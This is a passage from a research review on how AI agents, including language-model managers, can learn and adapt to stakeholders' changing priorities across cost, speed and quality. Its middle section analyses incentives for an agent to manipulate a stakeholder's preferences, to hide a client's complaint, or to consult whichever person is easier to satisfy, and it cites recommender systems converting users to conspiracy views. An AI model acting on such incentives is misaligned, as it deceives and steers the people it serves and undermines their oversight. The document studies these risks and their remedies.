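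*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* tested a mid-episode change of weights in a single run of Tetris, the game where the agent followed its weights best. The agent rotated pieces more often after the switch, but an agent that failed half the time could easily have produced the same result. Repeating the switch at many points in many episodes, and comparing the agent with one that had the new weights from the start, would show how often the agent fails and how much it loses.

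## Learning the new weights, and the incentive to influence them

A preference-conditioned policy can respond to new weights only if somebody enters them. A dissatisfied client is more likely to complain that the report is sloppy than to specify new weights, and the stakeholder who hears the complaint may not know how to turn it into numbers. Until the manager works out what has changed, it keeps using route A and losing 0.15 per report.

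The manager can try to infer the weights from what the stakeholder does, chooses or corrects. But a manager whose score depends on the stakeholder's preferences can also raise its score by changing those preferences.

### What a single choice reveals

Suppose the stakeholder compares a report from route A with one from route C and prefers C. If the preferences are a weighted sum, C's total must be higher than A's:

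0.2w_c + 0.3w_s + 0.95w_q > 0.9w_c + 0.5w_s + 0.4w_q

Here w_c, w_s and w_q are the weights on cost saving, speed and quality. The condition simplifies to 0.55w_q > 0.7w_c + 0.2w_s, which many sets of weights satisfy. With the weight on speed at 0.2, any weight on quality between 0.48 and 0.8 fits. If all weight vectors were equally likely beforehand, the choice rules out about 68% of them. Choosing C from all four routes would rule out about 77%.

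That is enough if the manager will only use these four routes, because C is the best route for every remaining weight vector. It may not be enough if a new supplier makes another route possible, say one worth (0.5, 0.3, 0.8). Under weights of (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the new route beats C by 0.61 to 0.595, but under (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) it loses by 0.64 to 0.67. Both weight vectors fit the stakeholder's earlier choice. If the manager asks the stakeholder to compare these two routes and the stakeholder prefers the new one, the weight on quality must be less than twice the weight on cost. With the weight on speed still at 0.2, the weight on quality is then between 0.48 and 0.53. Convex hull value iteration allows this kind of inference by finding the weights that fit each observed action and keeping those that fit all of them.

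This procedure breaks when a stakeholder's preferences change. If the stakeholder chose A over C last month and chooses C over A today, no weights satisfy both of the resulting inequalities. The conflict is a useful sign that priorities may have changed, but one of the choices could also have been a mistake. Discarding old choices quickly will make the manager treat mistakes as new priorities, and keeping them for a long time will delay its response to a real change.

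### Inference from demonstrations

Sometimes the stakeholder shows the manager what to do, for instance by running one project personally. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, infer weights from such behaviour in four steps:

1. Train an agent that can act under any weights.
2. Run it under many different weights and record the total reward vector each time. For half of these runs, make it take some second- or third-best actions.
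3. Train a second network to predict the weights from the reward vector.
4. Give this network the rewards from the real demonstration and read off the weights.

The user doesn't have to answer any questions, and the imperfect runs prepare the network for demonstrators who make mistakes.

Many weight vectors lead to the same behaviour, so the second network can't recover the exact weights. Because it minimises squared error, it predicts roughly the average of all the weights that fit. For a person who takes route C, that average is about (0.165, 0.159, 0.676). It may be some way from the true weights, but it still selects C, because the weights that favour a given route form a convex region, which contains the average of its points. Where Lu and colleagues know the regions, they therefore count an inference as correct if it falls in the right one.

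By this standard, their method was right every time on a version of Deep Sea Treasure. Two older methods did worse, mainly on treasures that suit only a narrow range of weights. In a traffic simulation with five objectives, the new method's error was 95% lower than one older method's and 98% lower than the other's. In a game of collecting items, its error was about 75% lower than both. The new method was also faster, because the older methods train a new agent for every guess.

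The demonstrators in these tests were trained agents, and the researchers averaged 100 demonstrations for each set of weights, whereas a firm may see its stakeholder run only one project. People also differ in more than their preferences. In an earlier paper with the same title, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023) explicitly assume that preferences alone determine the expected rewards. A stakeholder who works slowly for lack of practice would violate this assumption, and the network could wrongly assign no weight to speed.

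### Comparisons and corrections

It takes less effort to compare two results than to produce one. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on comparisons, but they use them to answer a different question. Their teacher sees two stretches of behaviour together with a weight vector and judges which is better under those weights. A network then learns a reward vector that explains the answers, by the formula

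P(1 preferred to 0, given **w**) = exp(**w** · **R**₁) / (exp(**w** · **R**₀) + exp(**w** · **R**₁))

where **R**₀ and **R**₁ are the predicted total rewards of the two stretches. The weights are an input, and the method learns how well each piece of behaviour serves each objective. This would help a firm that can't measure quality directly. It doesn't tell the manager which weights the stakeholder now holds, and it assumes that judgments under given weights stay the same over time.

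The teacher in the experiments was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards. With this teacher, agents trained on the learned rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true ones on two of three standard problems, and better in simulations of energy storage and motorway driving. Each round of questions covered 300 pairs under each of ten weight vectors, or 3,000 answers in all. Few stakeholders would answer that many questions, especially under weights other than their own.

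The same formula can serve to infer weights if the manager already knows the routes' value vectors. The probability that the stakeholder prefers C to A is then

P(C preferred to A, given **w**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β**w** · (**V**(C) − **V**(A))))

where β measures how reliably the stakeholder picks the better option. This makes it possible to check the suggestion by Masters and colleagues that a few corrections could be enough. They add that nobody has explored this for teams of agents with verifiable rewards.

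Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the stakeholder has moved from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the stakeholder then replaces an A report with a C report. If β = 1, a stakeholder would do this 54% of the time with the new weights and 41% of the time with the old ones, so the correction is weak evidence. The manager would need 17 such corrections in a row to be 90% sure of the shift. If β = 10, the probabilities are 82% and 3%, and two corrections are enough. A few corrections can reveal a shift only if the stakeholder is decisive and the manager knows it.

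### Dynamic Preference Inference

Cao et al. go further and use no signal from a stakeholder. Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference, infers from the situation which objectives should matter. Their main illustration is a person in a food queue who at first waits patiently, then grows hungry and cuts in.

At each step, a network reads the last few states and outputs a probability distribution over weight vectors. The agent draws eight candidates from it, predicts the value vector it would achieve under each, and adopts the candidate **w** with the highest **w** · **V**(s, **w**). A preference-conditioned policy then chooses the action. Envelope Q-learning also searches over weights, but here the agent is searching for the weights it will act on.

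During training, the network learns to give weights a higher probability the better they score the agent's returns. Roughly,

probability of **w** ∝ prior(**w**) × exp(**w** · **G**)

where **G** is the estimated vector of returns. The prior keeps the weights from becoming extreme without good reason. A further penalty, 1 − cos(**w**, **G**), is smallest when the weights point in the same direction as the returns, so it discourages the agent from caring about objectives that currently yield little. Another term keeps the network's prediction close to the candidate the agent chose.

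Cao et al. tested the method in the food queue and in a maze, each with five objectives. In the queue, sudden events bring in more people, slow down the service or reduce the agent's energy. In the maze, they shorten the deadline, add hazards or double the energy each step uses. The table gives the average return and the share of attempts in which the agent got its food or reached the exit.

| Agent | Queue, return | Queue, success | Maze, return | Maze, success |
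|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.19 | 10.1% | 16.15 | 1.1% |
| Preset weights for each event | −3.54 | 25.1% | 10.36 | 0.01% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 10.34 | 40.0% | 30.16 | 59.0% |
| Ordinary agent trained on the return | 15.01 | 1.0% | 85.55 | 0.05% |
| Ordinary agent trained on success | −5.64 | 46.9% | −15.28 | 61.1% |
| Agent told about events, with hand-written rules for the weights | 14.41 | 49.3% | 40.33 | 62.9% |

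The method clearly beat fixed and preset weights, and it recovered faster than agents using them over the first eight steps after an event in the queue. On a simulated running robot with similar events, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 53% for preset weights and almost 100% for the agent with hand-written rules. Ordinary agents did better on the one measure they were trained for but very badly on the other.

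These are good results for an agent facing a changing environment, but they are not evidence that it can infer a person's changed preferences. The events alter deadlines, hazards and energy, while the return sums the objectives using one fixed set of evaluation weights. There is no simulated person whose weights the agent has to discover. Cao et al. show that the inferred weights align with the rewards after an event, but the training penalty encourages a very similar alignment.

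### Weights that are easy to satisfy

An agent that prefers weights with a high predicted score may choose them because they are easy to satisfy. Suppose the manager's candidates are the stakeholder's old and new weights. It can score 0.72 under the old weights with route A, but only 0.67 under the new ones with route C, so it would adopt the old weights although the stakeholder has abandoned them. The penalty can make this worse. If the manager has been following route A, its returns are (0.9, 0.5, 0.4). Route A yields little quality, so the penalty is 0.02 for the old weights and 0.29 for the new ones, even though a stakeholder who is getting too little quality has more reason to ask for it.

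The food queue raises the same worry. As the deadline approaches, the agent gives less weight to fairness and cuts in, which suits the agent but not the people behind it.

The best reply is that weights can be a means to an end. Liu, Tan and colleagues (*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, 2026) train a controller that can act under any weights, then freeze it. A second network learns to set the weights from the current state, and its only reward comes from a fixed higher goal, such as long-term survival. In their simulated exploration tasks, the agent might look for energy at first and turn to other achievements once it can no longer recharge. The agent did better than agents with fixed or hand-written priorities. Liu, Tan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far this method can fall short of the best possible policy. There is no shortfall if the frozen controller's behaviours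 are varied enough to reproduce that policy.

On this view, the changing weights don't have to match anyone's preferences, because the higher goal represents what the person wants. If the firm's real aim is to keep the client, and the client has just complained, the manager can learn to favour quality without being told. This answers the objection when the person has a stable aim that designers can measure. If the aim changes, the manager again needs evidence from the person.

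### The incentive to change the stakeholder's mind

So far the manager has only tried to learn the weights, but it could also affect them. Masters and colleagues include the weights in the state, which the manager's actions can change. The manager's reward also depends on the weights, and nothing in the model prevents its messages from changing what the stakeholder wants.

Suppose the manager is committed to route A when the stakeholder adopts the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The report scores 0.52 under these weights, but would score 0.72 if the manager talked the stakeholder back to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Policy sets reduce this incentive but don't remove it. A manager that can switch to route C scores 0.67 without persuasion, but would still score 0.05 more by keeping route A and successfully persuading the stakeholder. If each attempt at persuasion lowers the score by 0.02, the manager committed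 to A gains on average when the chance of success is above 10%, while the manager that can switch needs a chance above 40%.

The manager could do even better than returning to the old weights. If it convinced the stakeholder that only quality matters, route C would score 0.95. The best attainable weighted sum is a convex function of the weights, so it always reaches its highest value where a single objective has all the weight. A manager with complete control over the stakeholder's preferences would therefore make the stakeholder care about only one objective.

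Carroll and colleagues show that common ways of training AI systems create such incentives. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning typically counts each click when it happens, so it judges each recommendation by the user's preferences at that moment. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first one is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100 by his new preferences. The total over ten steps is 800, so the system learns to convert him.

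Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would make the system keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The manager has a similar incentive if the stakeholder can order a change of route. Under the old weights, switching from A to C lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.37, so a manager judged by those weights gains by keeping the client's complaint from the stakeholder.

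A general rule is hard to find because some influence is welcome. The manager might win the stakeholder back by lying about the client, or by pointing out that the client had read an outdated draft. The weights and scores could be identical in both cases. Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematical structure of a problem sometimes doesn't determine which behaviour is right, because people can reverse their judgment when the same numbers describe a different situation.

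### Learning processes an agent can't steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to aim for while already pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the advice. Banking earns 10 under the reward function that favours banking, and medicine earns 1 under the one that favours medicine.

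If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can guarantee the easier goal, banker, by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if no policy can change the expected reward function. The child's would be unriggable if each parent were independently equally likely to give either answer, because the child would then face even odds whichever parent they asked.

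An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. The chance of each goal is still one half, but the agent gains by swapping because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

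A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent can only discover facts about its environment that fix the reward function:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The sum runs over the environments μ that the agent might be in. The agent's actions can change how much it knows about μ, but not which reward function R belongs to each μ. The child's learning process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse also holds, in expectation, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

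With a riggable process, an agent may accept a loss that is bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the client's finance director holds the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), its editor holds (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the manager will follow whichever of them it consults. Reaching the editor wastes nothing, while reaching the finance director wastes 0.03 by either person's weights. The manager goes to the finance director anyway, because it scores 0.69 by the director's weights, after subtracting the waste, and only 0.67 by the editor's. Both people would have preferred the same report without the waste.

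### What the remedies cost

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The method scores the agent by the goal the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. For the manager, the default could be to send the stakeholder no persuasive messages. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of scoring the next report, after the client has complained.

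| What the manager does | By the final weights | By the original weights | By the weights without persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps route A | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Switches to route C | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Restores the old weights, uses A | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Makes only quality count, uses C | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The manager does best by manipulating the stakeholder under the final weights, and by ignoring the complaint under the original weights. Under the counterfactual weights, it should switch to C and gains nothing from persuasion, so even a small penalty for persuading deters it.

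But the manager can't observe those counterfactual weights and has to estimate them. Designers must also choose the default before the work begins, and a bad choice can discard useful information. Suppose the client complained because of a poor draft. If the default produces no draft, the counterfactual client never complains, so the manager would carry on with route A even though the actual client has learned something about what it needs.

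Another remedy is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. If persuasion lowers the value of the current report by 0.12 and raises that of each later one by 0.05, the manager benefits only if it counts at least three later reports. A manager that plans one report at a time has no incentive for this persuasion, but it still gains from persuasion that works immediately, and it neglects worthwhile investments such as training a reviewer. Carroll and colleagues likewise consider the planning horizon a useful but imperfect control, since shortening it can create other incentives to influence people.

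They also compare eight definitions of what an AI system should optimise when preferences can change. Each one either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour in many situations. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whether a person's past or future wishes should count.

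### One person who changes, or several who disagree

Contradictory choices may also come from different people. If the finance director picks A over C and the editor picks C over A, the manager receives the same two inequalities as when one person changes their mind. A person's later choice normally replaces their earlier one, but choosing later doesn't give one person more authority than another.

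Researchers often use the same technique for preferences that differ between people and preferences that change over time. Li (2024), in *Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, trains a single preference-conditioned policy to serve several experts with different preferences and to handle preferences that shift within a task. When people disagree in rating an AI system's behaviour, Mu and colleagues suggest treating their judgments as made under different weights. This works well if each person gets a separate result, such as a car that drives cautiously for one owner and quickly for another.

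It doesn't settle what to do when everyone receives the same report. A manager that treats the two people as one stakeholder may infer weights that neither holds. If it sees equally many choices for A and for C, the best-fitting weights are those of a person indifferent between them, such as (0.32, 0.2, 0.48). If it follows the latest message, it may switch back and forth and incur a penalty for every change.

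Someone must therefore decide how to combine the preferences. Averaging the two weight vectors gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which makes route A best. The finance director then gets 0.72 from every report and the editor gets 0.52. Alternating between A and C would lower the finance director's average to 0.545 and raise the editor's to 0.595, so the editor would gain less than the finance director would lose. The editor may still consider alternating fairer, because averaging the weights never produces the editor's preferred report.

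The manager shouldn't make this decision while its own score depends on the outcome. If it can choose whom to consult, or how much each answer counts, it can favour the person who is easier to satisfy, as the child does by asking the mother. The firm can prevent this by agreeing with the client, before work begins, on whose preferences count and how to combine them.

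## Language-model agents that trade cost, latency and quality

The managers that Masters and colleagues tested are language models that read a project description and choose what to do next. They were never trained on reward vectors. A stakeholder can tell such a manager in plain words that quality now matters more than cost, so it may not need a weight vector. Several recent experiments offer evidence on whether this works, although most change the user's requirements rather than the weights.

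### What the MA-Gym results measure

MA-Gym, the simulator that Masters and colleagues released in October 2025, contains 20 projects, including a marketing campaign, a product recall and a contract negotiation. Each has a graph of tasks, a team of AI and simulated human workers, and a stakeholder with weights on three to seven objectives. In the legal projects, for example, the weights are 35% for governance, 25% for compliance, 20% for quality, and 10% each for speed and cost.

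Masters and colleagues compared three managers based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The first reasoned step by step before every action. The second assigned every task to the most suitable worker at the start and planned nothing further. The third took random actions as a baseline. Each manager ran every project five times, with at most 100 actions per run.

| Manager | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
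|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |

Goal completion measures how many of the deliverables the team produced, with more points for critical ones. Constraint adherence falls with each broken rule, and drops to 0 if the rule is a hard constraint. The step-by-step manager scored higher on constraint adherence but lower on goal completion. It was also slow, averaging 46.9 simulated hours, because many tasks had to wait for human workers. Assigning everything at the start greatly shortened 16 of the 20 projects. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm.

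The results don't show what happens when preferences change. An appendix describes a standard pattern in which the stakeholder emphasises speed at first, quality from about step 35 and compliance from about step 70. But the list of projects doesn't indicate which ones follow this pattern, and the results don't compare runs with changing weights to runs with fixed ones. Workers also join or leave during the projects, which could also cause failures.

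Neither score in the table depends on the weights. A separate score, preference alignment, is a weighted sum of the results, but its formula doesn't specify which weights to use if they change during a run. To isolate the effect of the change, researchers could run each project once with the final weights from the start and once switching to them at step 35, then score both runs by the final weights. The difference would be the loss from learning the new weights late.

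Masters and colleagues also repeated the step-by-step runs with an older model, GPT-4.1. GPT-5 split tasks 14.5 times as often and added 26 times as many dependencies between them, while GPT-4.1 spent more of its actions on messages and status checks. GPT-5 completed more goals, but the two models had similar scores for preference alignment, so more active planning evidently did little for the stakeholder's weighted objectives. Both models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

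### Searching once for many workflows

Policy sets can also work for language-model agents. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) computes a set of workflows, which are plans for which model calls to make and in what order. One workflow might answer a question with a single call, while another writes several answers, compares them and revises the best. Each workflow has five scores: accuracy, cost (in tokens), latency (in consecutive calls), robustness to rewording of the question, and consistency across repeated runs.

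The search builds workflows one step at a time. Each trial goes as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector at random and start with an empty workflow.
2. Ask a language model for up to four possible next steps, such as adding a reviewer or finishing. Choose one that has done well under similar weights or that the search has rarely tried.
3. Ask the model to turn this step into a concrete instruction. Repeat from step 2 until the workflow is complete or the search reaches a partial workflow it hasn't seen before.
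4. Run a complete workflow and record its five scores. For a partial one, use a small neural network to predict the scores that would require running it.
5. Go back along the path and add the result to the set of value vectors stored at each partial workflow, deleting dominated vectors.

Because of the last step, a trial under one set of weights also improves the answers for other weights. MoFlow is based on convex hull value iteration but treats chance differently. Suppose a step leads to an accuracy of 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, with the other scores equal. Convex hull value iteration stores the average, 0.7, whereas MoFlow stores 0.9, as though it could choose the outcome. Lu and colleagues accept this overestimate because it saves a lot of computation, and they report only scores from workflows they have actually run.

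When a user supplies weights, the program starts at the empty workflow and repeatedly takes the step with the highest stored weighted total. This requires no further model calls. On SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, the search found workflows ranging from a single repair step using 25,000 tokens to four steps using 194,000.

Lu and colleagues compared MoFlow with six other workflow generators on six benchmarks, two each in mathematics, programming and question answering. They reran every competitor for each of eleven weight vectors, while MoFlow searched once per benchmark without being given those weights. Its average hypervolume was 24.0, against 21.7 for the best competitor. A version that relied entirely on predicted scores during the search reached 24.4 with about 2% of the tokens. However, its neural network had been trained on results from full searches of the same six benchmarks,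 so a firm with a new kind of task would first have to pay for full searches on that task.

The full search used between 116 and 597 million tokens per benchmark. Rerunning a competing method for all eleven weight vectors used roughly 62 to 316 million, so a firm that expects only a few preference changes may save nothing by searching in advance. Lu and colleagues also used a single random seed, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

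Hypervolume doesn't measure controllability, so the results show that MoFlow finds a good set of workflows, but not how reliably the lookup gives each user the right one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover non-convex parts of the Pareto front because it relies on weighted sums.

MoFlow chooses a workflow before execution, and its experiments don't change the weights after a workflow has started. In principle, a manager could begin the lookup at the partial workflow matching its completed steps, because the search stores value vectors there too. But those vectors describe typical performance on a benchmark, not what the first steps produced on the current task, so the manager couldn't tell a promising half-finished report from a hopeless one. The search may also have tried few continuations from that point, since it mostly visits a partial workflow under weights that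 make that workflow look promising.

The choice between a weighted sum and a set also arises when a firm assigns agents to computers. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (Ismayilov, 2026) compares both kinds of algorithm on completion time, cost and machine use. This planning also happens before the agents run.

### Three uses of changing weights

Weights can change at different stages of a language model's life, and the phrase "dynamic weighting" doesn't reveal which stage an author means.

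| What changes | Who changes it | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights during training | The training algorithm | One finished model with one trade-off |
| A setting before a response | The user or operator | A different trade-off for the next response |
| Priorities during a task | The stakeholder | The agent must adapt work already under way |

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, change the weights during training. They trained language models, mainly on mathematics problems, to give correct, short and clear answers. Their more flexible method starts with equal weights and updates them after each batch of problems by the rule

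wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(c × ∇Jᵢ · (∇J₁ + ∇J₂ + ∇J₃))

and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Here ∇Jᵢ is the change in the network's parameters that would improve objective i fastest, and c controls the size of the update. An objective gains weight relative to the others if there is still a lot to learn about it, or if learning it also helps with them.

With the training algorithm GRPO, this method reached an accuracy of 0.836 with answers averaging 650 tokens. Fixed weights that favoured accuracy gave the same accuracy with 831 tokens. With another algorithm, RLOO, the new method's answers were again shorter, but its accuracy of 0.820 was slightly below the 0.830 of the best fixed weights.

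During training, the weight on short answers fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The algorithm shifted weight to objectives that were harder to learn because the model had quickly learned to be brief, not because users wanted longer answers. Adjusting the weights this way improves training, but a user who later wants a different trade-off still has to retrain the model.

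The second method of Lu and colleagues keeps the user's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. It changes how strongly the model learns at each step, but not the exchange rate between objectives. In standard GRPO, the factor should largely cancel out when the algorithm standardises the rewards, so the apparent gains from combining it with GRPO need to be confirmed in repeated runs before anyone can rely on them.

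### Setting the trade-off before a response

Steerable fine-tuning lets the user adjust a model's trade-offs after training. In their review, Lu and colleagues describe models that take the preference weights as an input, like the preference-conditioned policies for games and robots. Another approach is to train several models and then mix them in proportions that depend on the user's weights. Either way, a user who wants shorter answers can change the weights and ask again.

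Lu and colleagues object that these methods usually rely on weighted sums and therefore miss policies in concave parts of the Pareto front. The objection is weaker for language models than for deterministic agents, because language models normally sample their words at random. But a network of limited size can't represent every randomised policy, so the front may still have some concave parts in practice.

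A model router leaves the models as they are and chooses which one should handle each request. Ismayilov describes a router by Ong and others that learns to choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. With a weighted sum, the rule for a cost setting is simple. The router should use the strong model if

w_quality × expected gain in quality > w_cost × expected loss of cost saving

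Suppose the strong model would raise a draft's quality score by 0.2 and lower its cost-saving score by 0.3, with no effect on speed. Under the stakeholder's original weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for cost, speed and quality, the gain is worth 0.04 and the loss 0.18, so the cheap model should write the draft. Under the new weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the gain is worth 0.12 and the loss 0.06, so the strong model should write it. If the router predicts quality and cost separately, the new weights change its decision without retraining.

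An operator can change a router's setting or a steerable model's preference weights between any two calls, even in the middle of a report. The next call uses the new trade-off, but earlier drafts don't change. A router that handles each request separately may also save money on an outline but make every later step more expensive. To avoid this, it would have to estimate the value of the whole remaining task, as an agent does with the Bellman equation.

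### Changing a task in words

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) observed people changing their minds while they supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a computer. They had their own standards for what was good enough and sometimes had preferences they might not think to mention. The agent struggled to backtrack and adapt to their requests.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 315 customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer switches from one goal to another, for instance from reviewing bank transactions to disputing one. To recover from a change, an agent only has to acknowledge the new goal and not hand the customer over to a human. On a new set of airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nevertheless had a higher overall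 task score than GPT-4o, 69.9% against 59.5%.

A customer can move on to another goal without contradicting the earlier one. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied messages that add, correct or withdraw part of a request. They used 165 web tasks and sent the message after 60% of the number of actions the agent took in an uninterrupted run. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and most of its successes came within the first ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed about 38%.

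Zou and colleagues also ran the agents without the message but judged them by the final request. When the missing message would have corrected a mistake, most models almost never succeeded, so success depended on using the correction. Handling an added requirement took hardly any extra actions on average, but it took about 1,700 more tokens per task for Haiku and 140 more for Opus. These tests leave out irreversible losses, because a change never invalidates the progress an agent has already made.

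### When old instructions persist

Even if everything can be undone, an agent can go wrong because the old request is still in the conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that measures this. It takes tasks with an existing grading method, such as programming and mathematics problems, and turns each into a conversation in which a simulated user adds requirements, replaces some and withdraws others until the final request is the same as the original task. Each model can then attempt the same task in both forms.

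Eight models attempted 125 tasks. They completely solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when the request came in a single message, but only between 18% and 26% in the conversations with the most changes. The length of the conversation explains little of this drop. In a control experiment, the user gave the full request at the start and then only confirmed it for the same number of turns. The average score in the control was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the conversations with changes.

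*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 181 web tasks. A revision arrives when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the first search results, so that fast and slow agents receive it at a comparable point. Some revisions add a requirement, some replace one, and others replace one only under a condition. For example, a user who wants a daytime flight might accept an overnight one if flying by day costs over $150 more.

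| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with all requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.698 | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.681 | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.604 | 39.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.598 | 28.2% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also judged the results, which may have favoured its own runs. These figures don't isolate the effect of changing the request, because some tasks would be hard in any form. For 30 tasks whose revisions only added requirements, DynaRev also tested the agents with all the requirements given at the start. Giving the requirements in stages instead raised the score in 32% of cases, lowered it in 28% and made no difference in the rest.

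This seems to conflict with the large losses in IntentFlux, but none of the 30 tasks involved withdrawing or replacing a requirement. Together with the control experiment, these results suggest that agents handle late information fairly well but outdated information much less well. Re-ranking priorities is an example of the harder case, because the old priorities remain in the conversation and contradict the new ones.

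An agent's first actions after its instructions change don't reliably show whether it has adapted. In DynaRev, the actions immediately after a revision fitted the new instruction in 67% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Even when they did, the agents ultimately met only 59% to 72% of the revised requirements. In one case, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but still chose the more expensive one.

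### Continuing, restarting and restating

Both benchmarks also tested ways to help the agent. DynaRev tried several with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a subset of the tasks. Rewriting all the instructions into one current request, without resetting the browser, raised the average score from 0.647 to 0.718 and cut the number of steps from 50.3 to 44.9. Resetting the browser alone lowered the score to 0.586, and doing both lowered it to 0.525. Resetting discarded useful progress, and the agent often used up its budget of 100 steps. A manager that has to change plans should therefore keep the progress it can still use, even if it discards the old description of the goal.

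In IntentFlux, ordinary conversation summaries didn't reliably help. The agent scored 0.354 and 0.392 with them and 0.367 without. A summary can preserve both an old requirement and its replacement. A tool called StateForge instead keeps an explicit list of the requirements that still apply and removes conclusions the agent drew from outdated ones, which raised the score to 0.467. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the correct final list, the score rose to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a single message. Uncertainty about what the user now wants therefore explains less than half of the loss. The agent still had the old conversation in its context, and it didn't always follow the correct requirements even when given them.

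### Instructions in place of weights

The case for doing without weights is that language can express much more. A client can raise an objective that nobody listed, such as confidentiality. An instruction can set a threshold that no weighted sum can represent, such as "at least this good, then as cheap as possible". It can also include an exchange rate, as when the traveller values a daytime flight at $150. An agent that understands such instructions avoids several of the limits of policy sets without retraining.

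But priorities stated in words are often too vague to determine a decision. Suppose the stakeholder writes only that quality now matters more than cost. If the weight on speed stays at 0.2, any weight on quality between 0.4 and 0.8 fits that statement. Route A is best up to 0.48 and route C above it, so the manager could choose a weight that fits and still pick the wrong route. It would have to ask how much more quality matters, or show the stakeholder both routes and their costs.

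The evidence on consistency also calls for caution. Agents often fail on the four benchmarks with simulated users, even though these involve changes in goals or requirements, which are usually easier to check than a shift in emphasis. But failing a requirement usually spoils the result, while slightly misjudging priorities near a switching point causes little regret. A failure rate on these benchmarks therefore can't be converted into regret.

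One practical advantage of a weight vector over a conversation is that new weights completely replace the old ones, leaving no outdated statement of priorities for the agent to misread. Plans made under the old weights may still survive. A manager could combine the two by using a language model to turn the stakeholder's messages into an explicit record of current weights and requirements, then using that record to choose from a set of workflows like MoFlow's. The stakeholder could check the record before work continues.

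Researchers could test both designs by describing the four routes to an agent, stating the client's complaint in words and recording which route the agent chooses. If the stakeholder's true weights are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), an agent that stays with route A loses 0.15, one that moves to route D loses 0.11, and one that moves to route C loses nothing. Repeating the test with different wordings, and with the complaint at different points in the conversation, would show how consistently the agent follows the new priority.
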